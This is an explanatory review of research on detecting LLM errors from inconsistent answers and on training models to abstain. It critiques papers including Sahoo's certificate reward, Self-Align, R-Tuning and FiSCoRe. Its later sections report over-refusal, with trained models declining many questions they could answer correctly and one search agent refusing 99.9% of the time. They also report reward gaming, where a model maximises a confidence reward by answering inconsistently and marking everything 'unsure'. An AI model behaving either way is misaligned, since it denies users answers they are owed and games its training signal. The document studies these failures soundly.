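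GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were already old when Cox and colleagues published. Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared 24 methods on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The sampling methods used five answers to one wording, and the rewording methods used the original question and four rewordings. The table shows AUROC for two methods of each kind, averaged over four models and three datasets of open-ended questions.

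| Method | Source of variation | Average | GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated sampling | 0.761 | 0.708 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated sampling | 0.783 | 0.724 |
| SPUQ | Rewording | 0.776 | 0.786 |
| Inverse-Entropy | Rewording | 0.756 | 0.774 |

On average, neither rewording nor sampling methods have an advantage. Rewording did better on trivia with GPT-5-mini, although the best sampling method reached 0.764. It did worse on the conversational dataset CoQA with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, where the rewording method SPUQ scored 0.705 and the sampling method SelfCheckGPT scored 0.767.

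Asking the model for its confidence worked about as well as either. When Wang and Zhang had each model list several candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, the average AUROC was 0.771 from a single response and 0.825 from five. Since one well-designed prompt can detect errors about as well, selecting training questions by rewording needs some other benefit to be worth the extra computation. But confidence scores also vary with wording. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that equivalent rewordings can change the scores substantially, even for methods with formal statistical guarantees. They combine scores from several rewordings to reduce the problem.

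Some evidence suggests that inconsistency goes with wrong answers because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Jacomy and Borra measured the fame of 128 people by their Wikipedia page views over five years, and found a correlation of 0.72 between fame and how consistently the models gave a person's birth date. GPT-4 reached 80% consistency for people with about 100,000 views, while an older GPT-3 model reached it only at about a million. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in search results. Questions that ChatGPT got wrong returned about 7.5 million Google results, compared with 10.9 million for those it got right. Models probably encounter obscure facts less often in training, so we would expect this pattern if inconsistency reflects missing knowledge and not just difficulty with language.

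### When the model has the answer after all

Some inconsistent answers come from partial knowledge. For a typical person in Jacomy and Borra's experiment, the standard deviation of GPT-4's dates was 296 days, compared with about 46 years for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 often seems to have had roughly the right period but not the exact day. Entropy does not capture this difference, because two dates a month apart fall into separate groups, just as two dates a century apart do.

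In other cases the model can produce the exact answer but doesn't do so under every wording. This was true of about 32% of the SimpleQuestions items before Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Jacomy and Borra would not call this knowledge. They use the philosophical idea of epistemic luck, which says that a belief that is true only by accident isn't knowledge. If a model gives a different birth date when "exact" replaces "precise" in the question, a correct answer looks accidental.

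Saying that a model does not know an answer if rewording the question changes it is a reasonable use of the word "know", but it can mislead someone choosing a training target. If a model answers correctly for seven wordings out of ten, teaching it to say "I don't know" would discard a right answer it already usually gives. One right answer in ten is weaker evidence that the model knows, since it may be a lucky guess.

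If a rewording changes what a question asks, inconsistent answers don't show whether the model knows the answer to the original. Yang and colleagues had models reword multiple-choice science questions in four ways, from replacing words with synonyms to restructuring the whole question. One prompt included an example about George, who warms his hands by rubbing them. The original question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat, but the sample paraphrase asks how George can produce the most heat and "which part of the skin would be most effective". A model that follows this example will learn to add questions and change their subject.

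Accuracy fell as the rewordings became freer. On the ARC-Challenge science test, Mistral-7B got 74.2% of the original questions right. The most common answer across ten rewordings was right for 61.9% of questions when the rewordings used synonyms and 52.5% when they were free paraphrases. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the meaning of the question.

This also makes their detection results look better than they are. Agreement across the synonym versions had an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.600 for repeated sampling of the original wording. But the two figures describe different sets of answers. Rewording caused additional errors, and the answers to those questions presumably disagreed, which made the errors easy to detect. The Brier score also takes the lost accuracy into account, and it barely changed. It was 0.512 with synonyms and 0.517 when the evaluator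 simply assigned full confidence to every original answer. (Yang and colleagues use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.)

Even a small rate of faulty rewordings affects many questions. Zhao and colleagues checked samples of their factual rewordings by hand and found that 93% to 95% kept the original meaning, depending on the model that wrote them. If 5% of rewordings are faulty and the faults are independent, 40% of questions with ten rewordings will have at least one faulty rewording, and at a 7% fault rate, 52% will. Not every faulty rewording changes the answer, but a loop that selects any question with more than one group of answers will include many that the model can answer.

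An entropy threshold would help. One stray answer among ten gives an entropy of about 0.33 nats, so a threshold slightly above that would exclude such cases. But the loop would also miss questions on which a single sound rewording had exposed a real gap in the model's knowledge.

Grouping errors also make models look more inconsistent than they are. Zhao and colleagues found that their program kept together only 81% to 90% of the pairs of factual answers that a person had put in the same group. It treated the remaining pairs as disagreements, although the answers meant the same thing.

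### Wrong answers that never vary

Rewording a question can't reveal that a model doesn't know the answer if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the same wording at a moderate temperature, and they called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

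Semantic entropy is almost useless for detecting consistent errors. Across the four models that Tan and colleagues tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC averaged 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. A score of 0.46 is below chance (0.5), so consistent errors look slightly more trustworthy than right answers. This is because consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, whereas right answers sometimes vary.

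Other signals detect consistent errors better. When Tan and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score, the AUROC for consistent errors on TriviaQA was between 0.68 and 0.75. Probes of the models' hidden states did about as well, at 0.69 to 0.79, even though they were trained on science questions. So a model often contains some trace of an error even when its answers are unanimous, and training could use that trace.

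Tan and colleagues repeated a single wording, and a new wording would probably change some of the wrong answers they counted as consistent, but other errors persist under rewording. In Jacomy and Borra's experiment, Falcon-7B gave the same birth date under every wording for 20 of 128 people, and only one of those dates was right. FLAN-T5 was perfectly consistent for four people and never gave a correct date.

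We can also work out from Jacomy and Borra's figures how many of GPT-4's errors rewording would have missed. Jacomy and Borra don't report how many people GPT-4 was perfectly consistent about, but its accuracy of 90.8% on those people and 54.4% overall is only possible if it was right about 59 of 65 or 69 of 76. GPT-4 was therefore consistently wrong about six or seven people, and its answers about them make up 10% to 12% of its wrong outputs.

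The share is probably higher for newer models. The AUROC for all errors is an average of the scores for consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. If a share s of the errors is consistent, the figures from Tan and colleagues imply that semantic entropy should have an overall AUROC on TriviaQA of

0.46 × s + 0.91 × (1 − s).

For GPT-5-mini, Wang and Zhang measured 0.708, which gives a share of about 45%. The share is about 40% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 20% for two smaller Qwen3 models. These estimates are rough because they apply detection scores from older models to newer ones, and because the two teams sampled answers differently. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 also get nearly 90% of TriviaQA right, so some of their remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Rewording should miss somewhat fewer errors than resampling, because it did better with GPT-5-mini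 on the same questions.

A training loop that selects questions by inconsistency therefore misses perhaps a tenth of the errors in a model like GPT-4, and possibly a third or more in stronger models. If confidence is measured by agreement among the model's answers, the missed errors also damage calibration the most, because each gets a confidence of 1.

Comparing answers with a different model would find many of these errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A loop could therefore also select questions on which two models disagree, although it would still need an answer key to tell which was right.

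## What happens when a model is trained on difficult questions it wrote itself?

Selecting training questions by inconsistency requires the model to answer every candidate several times, and it misses questions that the model consistently gets wrong. Training on hard questions the model writes itself would be simpler, but the model can't be expected to write questions on request about its unknown unknowns, the gaps it doesn't recognise. Researchers have instead tried two recipes. One combines two fields in a single question, in the hope that the model can't handle the combination. The other changes an answerable question until it has no answer.

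### Joining two fields

Sahoo used the first recipe in a June 2026 paper for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. The source questions came from the Stack Exchange discussion sites and a set of US medical licensing questions. Sahoo sorted them into seven fields, mostly by keyword, and paired the fields in all 21 combinations. Qwen3-14B then combined one question from each field in a pair into a new question. Sahoo also had it list the concepts required from each field and fill in a number called "uu_confidence", and kept the questions with a value above 0.4.

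That number is the only check on whether a question is an unknown unknown, but the prompt never explains what it means, and the form the model fills in already contains the value 0.8. Of 7,404 prompts, 7,347 produced a question that Sahoo kept and 53 produced output that the program couldn't read, so the threshold rejected at most four questions.

### A certificate of ignorance

The trained model fills in a form that Sahoo calls a Structured Ignorance Certificate. The form is in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and has four fields: the missing knowledge, the concepts needed, a search query, and the model's confidence that it lacks the knowledge.

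One of the test questions asks how the evolution of antibiotic resistance and the patent system together affect the long-run supply of antibiotics. The trained model's certificate lists the selection pressure for resistance, periods of market exclusivity, the economics of antibiotic stewardship and the effects of expiring patents. That list would make a decent outline for an answer, so the model may know more than the certificate indicates. Another question, about reducing the control overhead of error correction in quantum computers, is labelled as a combination of engineering and computer science, though a specialist in quantum computing could presumably handle it alone.

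The reward for a valid certificate is

reward = 0.5 × ROUGE-L + 0.3 × min(1, number of concepts ÷ 3) + 0.2.

A certificate that isn't valid JSON gets 0. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the longest such sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, its usual form is

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n).

Sahoo compares the search query with the question's concept labels, which appear to be the ones Qwen3-14B listed when it wrote the question. Suppose the labels are "orbital velocity, momentum transfer, fault liability". The query "momentum transfer fault liability" shares four words with them and scores 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The query "Who pays when two satellites collide", which a person might really type into a search engine, scores 0.

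A valid certificate with three concepts and a useless query scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.50, half of the maximum. The formula only counts the concepts, so they can be unrelated to the question. In Sahoo's tests, the trained model's queries had an average ROUGE-L of 0.178, which adds about 0.09. A typical certificate therefore scored about 0.59, of which 0.50 came from its formatting and the number of concepts.

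Training ran for 500 steps of GRPO and took about nine hours on one GPU. The model wrote only two certificates for each question at each step. With two responses, the GRPO formula gives the better one the same advantage however small the difference in score. Once both certificates are valid and list three concepts, the only difference left is the wording of the query. From then on, training pushes the model towards queries that repeat the expected labels.

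Sahoo trained only on joined questions, with a prompt that instructs the model to explain why the question exceeds its knowledge. The training includes no questions that the model should answer, so the model can't learn from it to tell the two kinds apart. Other projects include both. *KnowRL* (2025) starts from answerable and unanswerable questions that the models generated and that were then verified. In *Abstain-R1*, about 70% of the reinforcement learning questions are answerable. On the rest, apart from a reward for formatting, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and a further 0.7 only if a second model judges that its explanation of what is missing matches a reference. This is a better way to reward such explanations, since a wrong explanation gets no credit.

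### What the training changed

Sahoo tested the trained model on 735 joined questions not seen in training. It produced valid JSON for all but four of them (99.46%), and nearly every certificate listed at least four concepts. The model clearly follows the format, but the prompt already specifies that format, and Sahoo doesn't report how often the original model followed it.

The one direct comparison with the original model covers 100 questions. Average ROUGE-L against the concept labels was 0.0421 before training and 0.0436 after, a relative gain of 3.6%. The score rose on 27 questions and stayed the same or fell on the other 73. Sahoo gives no margin of error, and a difference this small may well be due to chance. Both averages are far below the 0.178 for search queries, so the comparison presumably scored some other text, such as a whole response. Sahoo attributes the small gain partly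 to training not directly optimising overlap with this reference. But half of the reward is overlap with concept labels, so this score was the one most likely to improve.

The paper has "calibration" in its title but reports no calibration error. Neither the reward nor the evaluation uses the confidence stated on each certificate. Nobody tested the model on the questions either, so there is no accuracy to compare with that confidence. Measuring accuracy would take a lot of work because the questions, unlike quiz questions, don't come with answers. Someone would have to judge open-ended responses about topics such as antibiotic supply or liability for collisions in orbit.

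### The paraphrase-divergence classifier

Sahoo's study uses rewordings, but not to choose the training questions. It tests the hypothesis that a model's uncertainty shows in how inconsistently it responds to rewordings. Sahoo produced four rewordings of a question and had the model respond to all five versions. A small embedding model turned each response into a vector, and a program measured the similarity of every pair. A logistic regression classifier received four features: the average divergence, the largest divergence, the standard deviation of the similarities and the lowest similarity. If divergence means one minus similarity, as it usually does, the largest divergence and the lowest similarity carry the same information, so the classifier effectively had three features.

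Sahoo used three sets of 300 questions each. The known knowns were questions from the multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU, the known unknowns were MMLU questions made harder with a template, and the unknown unknowns were joined questions. Sahoo labeled the questions by where they came from, not by whether the model answered them correctly.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | 0.361 | 0.190 | 0.249 |
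| Known unknown | 0.466 | 0.530 | 0.496 |
| Unknown unknown | 0.469 | 0.627 | 0.536 |

The classifier's accuracy was 44.9% overall but varied widely between the classes. The table implies that it labelled about 401 of the 900 questions as unknown unknowns, and that 213 of those were exam questions or hardened exam questions. It correctly classified only 57 of the 300 ordinary exam questions. These results may overstate the classifier's accuracy because they cover all 900 questions and Sahoo mentions no separate test set. Unless Sahoo used cross-validation, the classifier was tested on the same questions it was trained on.

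The classifier may also have learned to detect the type of question. A question that joins two fields invites a long answer, and two long answers are more likely than two short ones to differ in wording, even when they agree. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way researchers construct unanswerable examples affects what a classifier learns. Its classifiers are probes that predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. One version was trained on unanswerable examples whose passage was on topic but lacked the answer. The other was trained on examples with the passage deleted, which are much easier to spot. On real passages from the reading dataset SQuAD 2.0, training on the harder examples gave an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B-it, compared with 0.923 and 0.904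 after training on the easier ones. The researchers had calibrated both versions on the same labelled examples, so rescaling could not remove the difference.

Sahoo also applied the classifier to the trained model's output on the 735 test questions. The average probability of "unknown unknown" was 0.389, and because this is above the one third expected by chance, Sahoo concludes that training moved the model's responses towards that type. But Sahoo gives no figure for the original model to compare it with. All 735 questions were joined questions, and a classifier that works at all should give such questions more than one third on average, whichever model responds. A higher score after training would mean that the model's responses to rewordings had become more varied, which would not be an improvement.

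Sahoo lists some of these weaknesses as limitations. Sahoo concedes that the classifier separates ordinary from hardened exam questions poorly, and that ROUGE-L rewards shared words instead of shared meaning. The study covers seven fields and a single 14-billion-parameter model. Sahoo noticed mild overfitting, didn't vary the weights in the reward, and didn't connect the certificates to a working search system. Connecting them would be the natural test of the idea, since a certificate is useful if its query finds a document that lets the model answer. Sahoo doesn't list the missing accuracy and calibration figures as a limitation.

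### Self-Align

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, had already tried the second recipe. Their method, Self-Align, begins with 5,568 items from existing datasets and 20 hand-written pairs, each made up of an answerable question and an unanswerable version of it. There are five pairs for each of four types:

- An incomplete question leaves out something needed, such as asking whether Priya said yes when the text mentions only Jay's proposal.
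- A futuristic question asks about something that hasn't happened, such as who will govern Texas in 2033.
- An incorrect question contains a false assumption, such as asking for the boiling point of wood.
- An ambiguous question has two readings, such as asking whether the fish is cooked when "the fish is ready to eat".

The training data come from the model itself, in a cycle of five steps.

1. The model receives an answerable question and the five pairs for one type, and rewrites the question so that it has no definite answer.
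2. The model writes a response. The prompt tells it what is wrong with the new question and shows it the original.
3. The model compares the new question and response with the original question and answer, and scores how different they are from 0 to 100. The program keeps those above 80.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the surviving questions and responses.
5. The fine-tuned model starts again with the same source questions.

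This avoids the difficulty in Sahoo's recipe, because it doesn't require the model to recognize the limits of its knowledge. Changing 2003 to 2033 makes a question unanswerable regardless of what the model has learned. The model also doesn't have to detect the flaw when it writes its training responses, because the prompt identifies it. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave these responses an average of 1.88 for honesty, compared with 0.84 for the model's ordinary responses. Fine-tuning is then meant to make the model respond the same way when the prompt doesn't identify the flaw.

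The filter is less convincing. Deng and colleagues reason that a model that can't tell whether a question has an answer can still tell whether two texts differ, but a large difference doesn't make a question unanswerable. One training example in the paper asks when Kim Il Sung became North Korea's leader and wrongly adds that he was continuing his ancestors' legacy. The model's response corrects the mistake and still answers the question, giving the year as 1948. The filter's prompt also includes an example of a good rewrite with a score of exactly 80, which the threshold would reject. Even so, the filter improved the results in their experiments, whereas one that asked the model to rate the quality of each response helped little and sometimes did harm.

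Deng and colleagues ran three rounds on two models, Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, with 3,000 to 5,500 examples in each. They stopped because the filter was discarding more than half of the new data and the results were no longer improving noticeably. They then asked the models whether questions were "known" or "unknown", using an existing test set, QnotA, and one they wrote, KUQP, each with 80 items per type. The table gives F1 before and after training.

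| Type | Vicuna, QnotA | Vicuna, KUQP | LLaMA-2, QnotA | LLaMA-2, KUQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.478 → 0.670 | 0.487 → 0.571 | 0.404 → 0.543 | 0.333 → 0.545 |
| Futuristic | 0.333 → 0.664 | 0.899 → 0.975 | 0.361 → 0.695 | 0.218 → 0.948 |
| Incorrect | 0.639 → 0.572 | 0.654 → 0.749 | 0.494 → 0.573 | 0.333 → 0.639 |
| Ambiguous | 0.737 → 0.812 | 0.825 → 0.874 | 0.459 → 0.693 | 0.436 → 0.812 |

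Fifteen of the sixteen scores rose after training. Deng and colleagues write that the method beats the untrained model in every category, but Vicuna got worse at spotting incorrect questions in QnotA. It scored 0.572 there after training, compared with 0.735 when it was simply asked to answer first and then judge the question.

The trained models did best on futuristic questions in KUQP, where a late year such as 2051 may be enough to identify a question as unanswerable. They scored much lower on the same type of question in QnotA, which other researchers wrote. Incomplete questions remained hard. Three of the four scores on them after training were between 0.54 and 0.57, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the questions are answerable.

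On the larger SelfAware benchmark, F1 rose from 0.193 to 0.626 for Vicuna and from 0.230 to 0.759 for LLaMA-2. If this is F1 for the unanswerable class, calling every question unanswerable would score 0.47, so the trained models learned to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They may have relied partly on the questions' style, since a classifier that only counts words can also separate them well.

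A model that can label a question correctly may still respond to it poorly. When GPT-4 compared open-ended responses from Vicuna on KUQP, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one 59.7% of the time. This fell to only 52.8% when the untrained model was prompted to reply "unanswerable" and explain why if the question had no answer. On QnotA, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the prompted one 60.6% of the time. Later rounds of training added little for LLaMA-2, whose third version beat its second in 51.3% of comparisons on QnotA and 50.6% on KUQP.

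Deng and colleagues also checked whether the training harmed the models' responses to questions with known answers. GPT-4 preferred the trained and untrained models' responses about equally often, with average win rates between 49% and 51%. This suggests that the training did not cause widespread refusals. But Deng and colleagues did not grade these responses against a key or look separately at the questions the model got wrong. We therefore can't know from this experiment whether the trained models became any more hesitant about questions they get wrong without realizing it.

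Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models and that GPT-4's judgements can depend on the order of the responses, so they averaged over both orders. All of the training questions of the ambiguous type came from puns. There seems to be no independent replication of Self-Align on newer models. *Abstain-R1* argues that models that learn to refuse through supervised fine-tuning often produce template-like refusals, and that rewording a question can change whether they refuse. This general criticism applies to Self-Align, which might then produce a new kind of paraphrase inconsistency, where the model spots the flaw in a question under one wording but misses it under another. Deng and colleagues did not test for this.

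### Questions nobody can answer

A stronger model can write the unanswerable questions instead. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and judged that 86.93% of o3-mini's problems were properly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Even with o3-mini, about one problem in eight would train a model to refuse something it might solve. Nobody made a similar check of Sahoo's questions, and the raters for Self-Align looked at the responses rather than the questions.

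Shi and colleagues mixed these altered problems into reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics. Without them, the training made models less likely to decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one hand-labelled set before training and 8% after. When altered problems made up a tenth of the training data, it declined 85%. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are not about mathematics, it declined 99%, compared with 9% when trained without the altered problems. The loss in accuracy ranged from nothing to 7 percentage points, depending on the mathematics test.

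The results don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. All five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had begun to refuse factual questions in general would have got the same SelfAware score. Every question also came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), offering that option can itself cause refusals. Adding "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions sharply lowered accuracy, and adding an unrelated random word had a similar effect.

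The reward also discourages the model from admitting ignorance when a question has an answer. Shi and colleagues gave 0 for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know" on a solvable problem, so the model does better to guess whenever it has any chance of being right. *Abstain-R1* goes further and deducts a point for "I don't know" on a solvable problem but nothing for a wrong answer. Both schemes therefore train the model to keep guessing on solvable problems it can't solve, which is where any unknown unknowns would be.

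Rewarding a model for refusing regardless of the question doesn't solve the problem either. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports experiments with search agents, models that look up information before they answer. Mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning led one agent, trained from scratch, to refuse 52.2% of the time. Agents first fine-tuned on examples kept confidently answering unanswerable questions. A fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing made an agent trained from scratch refuse 99.9% of the time.

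## Does it work to train a model to say "I don't know" where its answers vary?

Rewarding a model for every refusal can teach it to refuse everything. A more selective approach is to teach "I don't know" only where the model's own answers look unreliable. Four methods do this with factual questions:

- R-Tuning selects the questions that the model got wrong.
- R-Tuning-U selects the half of the questions on which the model's repeated answers vary most.
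- Semantic-entropy tuning selects questions whose answers vary in meaning by more than a set threshold.
- FiSCoRe rewards the model for calling an answer "unsure" when few of its other answers to the same question agree with it.

All four methods use one wording per question, so none tests training on paraphrase inconsistency. R-Tuning tests training on wrong answers, and the other three test training on sampling inconsistency. The methods make models more cautious, but the first three can make a model lose most of the right answers it would otherwise have given on unfamiliar questions.

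### R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer each training question once and compares its answer with the key. The main version of the method trains the model to answer every question and then say whether it is sure. Each training example contains the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. Only a variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the right answer with a phrase such as "It is not known". Both Tjandra and colleagues and An and Xu use this variant when they compare their own methods with R-Tuning.

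ParaRel, one of the main training sets, contains about ten phrasings of each fact because its creators wanted to measure how consistent models are. It would have suited a test of paraphrase inconsistency, but Zhang and colleagues kept only one phrasing per fact, which cut the dataset from 253,448 prompts to 25,133.

R-Tuning-R can make a model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. Before training, LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, got 37.8% of ParaRel questions right in the subject domains used for training and 34.4% in other domains. After training, it answered 44.1% of the questions in the training domains and got 86.0% of those right. In the other domains, it answered 28.1% and got 69.5% of those right. As a share of all questions, its right answers stayed at 37.9% in the training domains but fell to 19.5% in the other domains. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers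 would have raised these shares to 63.7% and 43.4%.

The trained model had learned something about which questions it could answer correctly. In the unfamiliar domains, the original LLaMA-7B correctly answered 63.1% of the questions that the trained version answered, nearly twice its overall rate. But these figures imply that the trained model refused 49% of the questions that the original got right in those domains, compared with 16% in the familiar ones.

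R-Tuning-U identifies the questions a model is unsure about by measuring how much its answers vary, rather than by checking them against an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the method computes the entropy of those answers. The half of the questions with the highest entropy are labelled "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure", so half of the training set counts as uncertain however much the model knows. The training examples still include the right answers.

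Selecting questions by how much the model's answers disagreed worked about as well as selecting them with the answer key. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each trained model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning-U, which uses disagreement, beat R-Tuning, which uses the answer key, in 8 of 12 comparisons.

R-Tuning-U is the closest of these experiments to the training loop because it also measured calibration. It selects questions by inconsistency, though only between samples, then fine-tunes the model on them and checks the model's confidence against true answers. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, the expected calibration error was 0.057 in familiar domains and 0.132 in unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.250 and 0.271 after ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning-U had the lower error in all 12 combinations of model size, dataset and domain.

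The comparison changes both the training and the way confidence is measured, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. For the ordinary model, confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree. For the R-Tuning-U model, it appears to combine the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". Some of the improvement may come from this change in measurement, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the error for the original model or for one trained with "unsure" on a random half of the questions. The R-Tuning-U model was also still overconfident in the unfamiliar domains, where its average confidence was 56.0% and its accuracy was 43.0%.

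### Semantic-entropy tuning

R-Tuning-U treats two answers as different if their wording differs, which is a problem when a model answers in full sentences. Tjandra and colleagues group answers by meaning instead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives a standard answer to each question at a temperature near zero, then ten more at a temperature of 1. If the semantic entropy of those ten answers is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the standard answer.

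The training examples therefore need no answer key, but choosing the threshold does. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine values and kept the one that worked best on 500 questions with known answers. The method also can't detect consistent errors, so if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, training teaches it to keep giving that answer without hedging.

The table shows the average accuracy-engagement distance, where lower is better. "Familiar" questions come from the same source as the 2,000 or more training questions, and long answers are complete sentences. To judge whether answers mean the same thing, one version of the method uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than the model being trained, and another uses the small model DeBERTa.

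| Questions and answers | Original model | Semantic entropy (Llama judge) | Semantic entropy (DeBERTa judge) | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, long | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 |
| Familiar, short | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 |
| Unfamiliar, long | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 |
| Unfamiliar, short | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 |

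Training helped in all four settings with the Llama judge, but with the DeBERTa judge it made the model do worse on long answers.

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 30.1% in hallucination. This compares its method's 0.364 with R-Tuning-U's 0.521 on familiar long answers, where R-Tuning-U did far worse than the original model. Compared with the original model, the reduction is 4.2%. R-Tuning-U probably failed because it depends on wording. Ten differently worded sentences have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, even if they all mean the same thing, and this is above the highest threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried, 2.25. Training would therefore have taught the model to refuse such questions at every threshold.

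Semantic-entropy tuning achieved about a seventh of the improvement possible with perfect abstention on familiar long answers, and about a third on unfamiliar short ones. These fractions assume that the original Llama model always answered. The distance for such a model equals its error rate, and would fall to the error rate divided by √2 if the model abstained from exactly the questions it gets wrong. Perfect abstention would therefore have reduced the distance from 0.380 to 0.269 on familiar long answers and from 0.525 to 0.371 on unfamiliar short ones.

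Tjandra and colleagues suggest that the small training set and fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters may have limited the method's performance. They leave calibration to future work. Their trained model either answers or refuses, so it gives no confidence level that an evaluator could check.

### Unfamiliar questions

An and Xu trained models with each of these methods on ParaRel and tested them on three other sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered correctly without abstaining. GRPO-SE uses the same training data as semantic-entropy tuning but trains with reinforcement learning.

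| Training | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| R-Tuning-U | 40.5 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Semantic-entropy tuning | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| GRPO-SE | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| FiSCoRe | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

After semantic-entropy tuning, the model kept nearly all of its right answers on ParaRel, but the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell by 44.4 percentage points, mostly because it abstained. The original model had answered 31.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so even if tuning had eliminated every error, the model would have lost about 1.4 right answers for each error removed.

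The trained model was also poor at separating questions it should refuse from those it should answer. Its F1 for abstaining on TriviaQA was 50.7, and a model that refused every question would have scored 48.0. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, it scored 50.4, slightly below the 51.5 for refusing every question.

These results conflict with those of Tjandra and colleagues, who found a modest improvement on unfamiliar questions. The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference, because An and Xu's Llama model would also have got much worse on the accuracy-engagement distance, going from 0.32 to about 0.54 on TriviaQA. The training data are a more likely explanation. Tjandra and colleagues trained on varied trivia, biomedical and encyclopedia questions, and they tuned the threshold. The results from Seo and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on ParaRel just by avoiding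 certain domains, which would help little on TriviaQA. If this is right, a training loop needs varied questions at least as much as a good measure of inconsistency.

Other researchers regard poor transfer as a general problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to new domains and models. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists excessive refusal and continued hallucination as possible results of abstention training.

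### FiSCoRe

The first three methods give each training question a single label, while FiSCoRe judges each answer separately. The model writes ten answers to a question and puts "sure" or "unsure" after each. A program then groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer. An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention.

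In one example, the correct answer was Minute Maid, the name of Coca-Cola's juice business. The trained model answered "maid" six times, "simply" twice and "fanta" twice. It marked the first six "sure" and the other four "unsure", which is the ideal result. A method that labels whole questions would have to give all ten answers the same label.

FiSCoRe's selection step is close to the training loop's, because An and Xu drop every question with a semantic entropy below 1. A question whose ten answers split into groups of five, three and two would just pass. An and Xu say that questions with uniform answers would teach the model to abstain too rarely and provide little signal for GRPO, which learns from differences within a group of responses.

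The confidence reward fails when used alone, because a model can earn it in full by giving inconsistent answers and marking them "unsure". The trained model ended up abstaining on almost every question. Marking answers "unsure" is presumably easier to learn than settling on one answer, since the model's answers to the training questions already vary.

The working version therefore needs a correct answer for every training question. In An and Xu's listed settings, the reward for a correct answer is four times the reward for a matching confidence label. FiSCoRe is largely ordinary training for accuracy, which helps explain why Llama's score on ParaRel rose above the untrained model's.

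On unfamiliar questions, FiSCoRe did much better than the supervised methods. Llama's share of right answers on TriviaQA fell by only 6.7 points, and its scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell by at least 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of right answers there barely fell, from 51.7% to 51.3%, whereas semantic-entropy tuning reduced it to 10.7%. The losses were larger elsewhere. On Natural Questions, Llama with FiSCoRe lost 42% of the original model's right answers.

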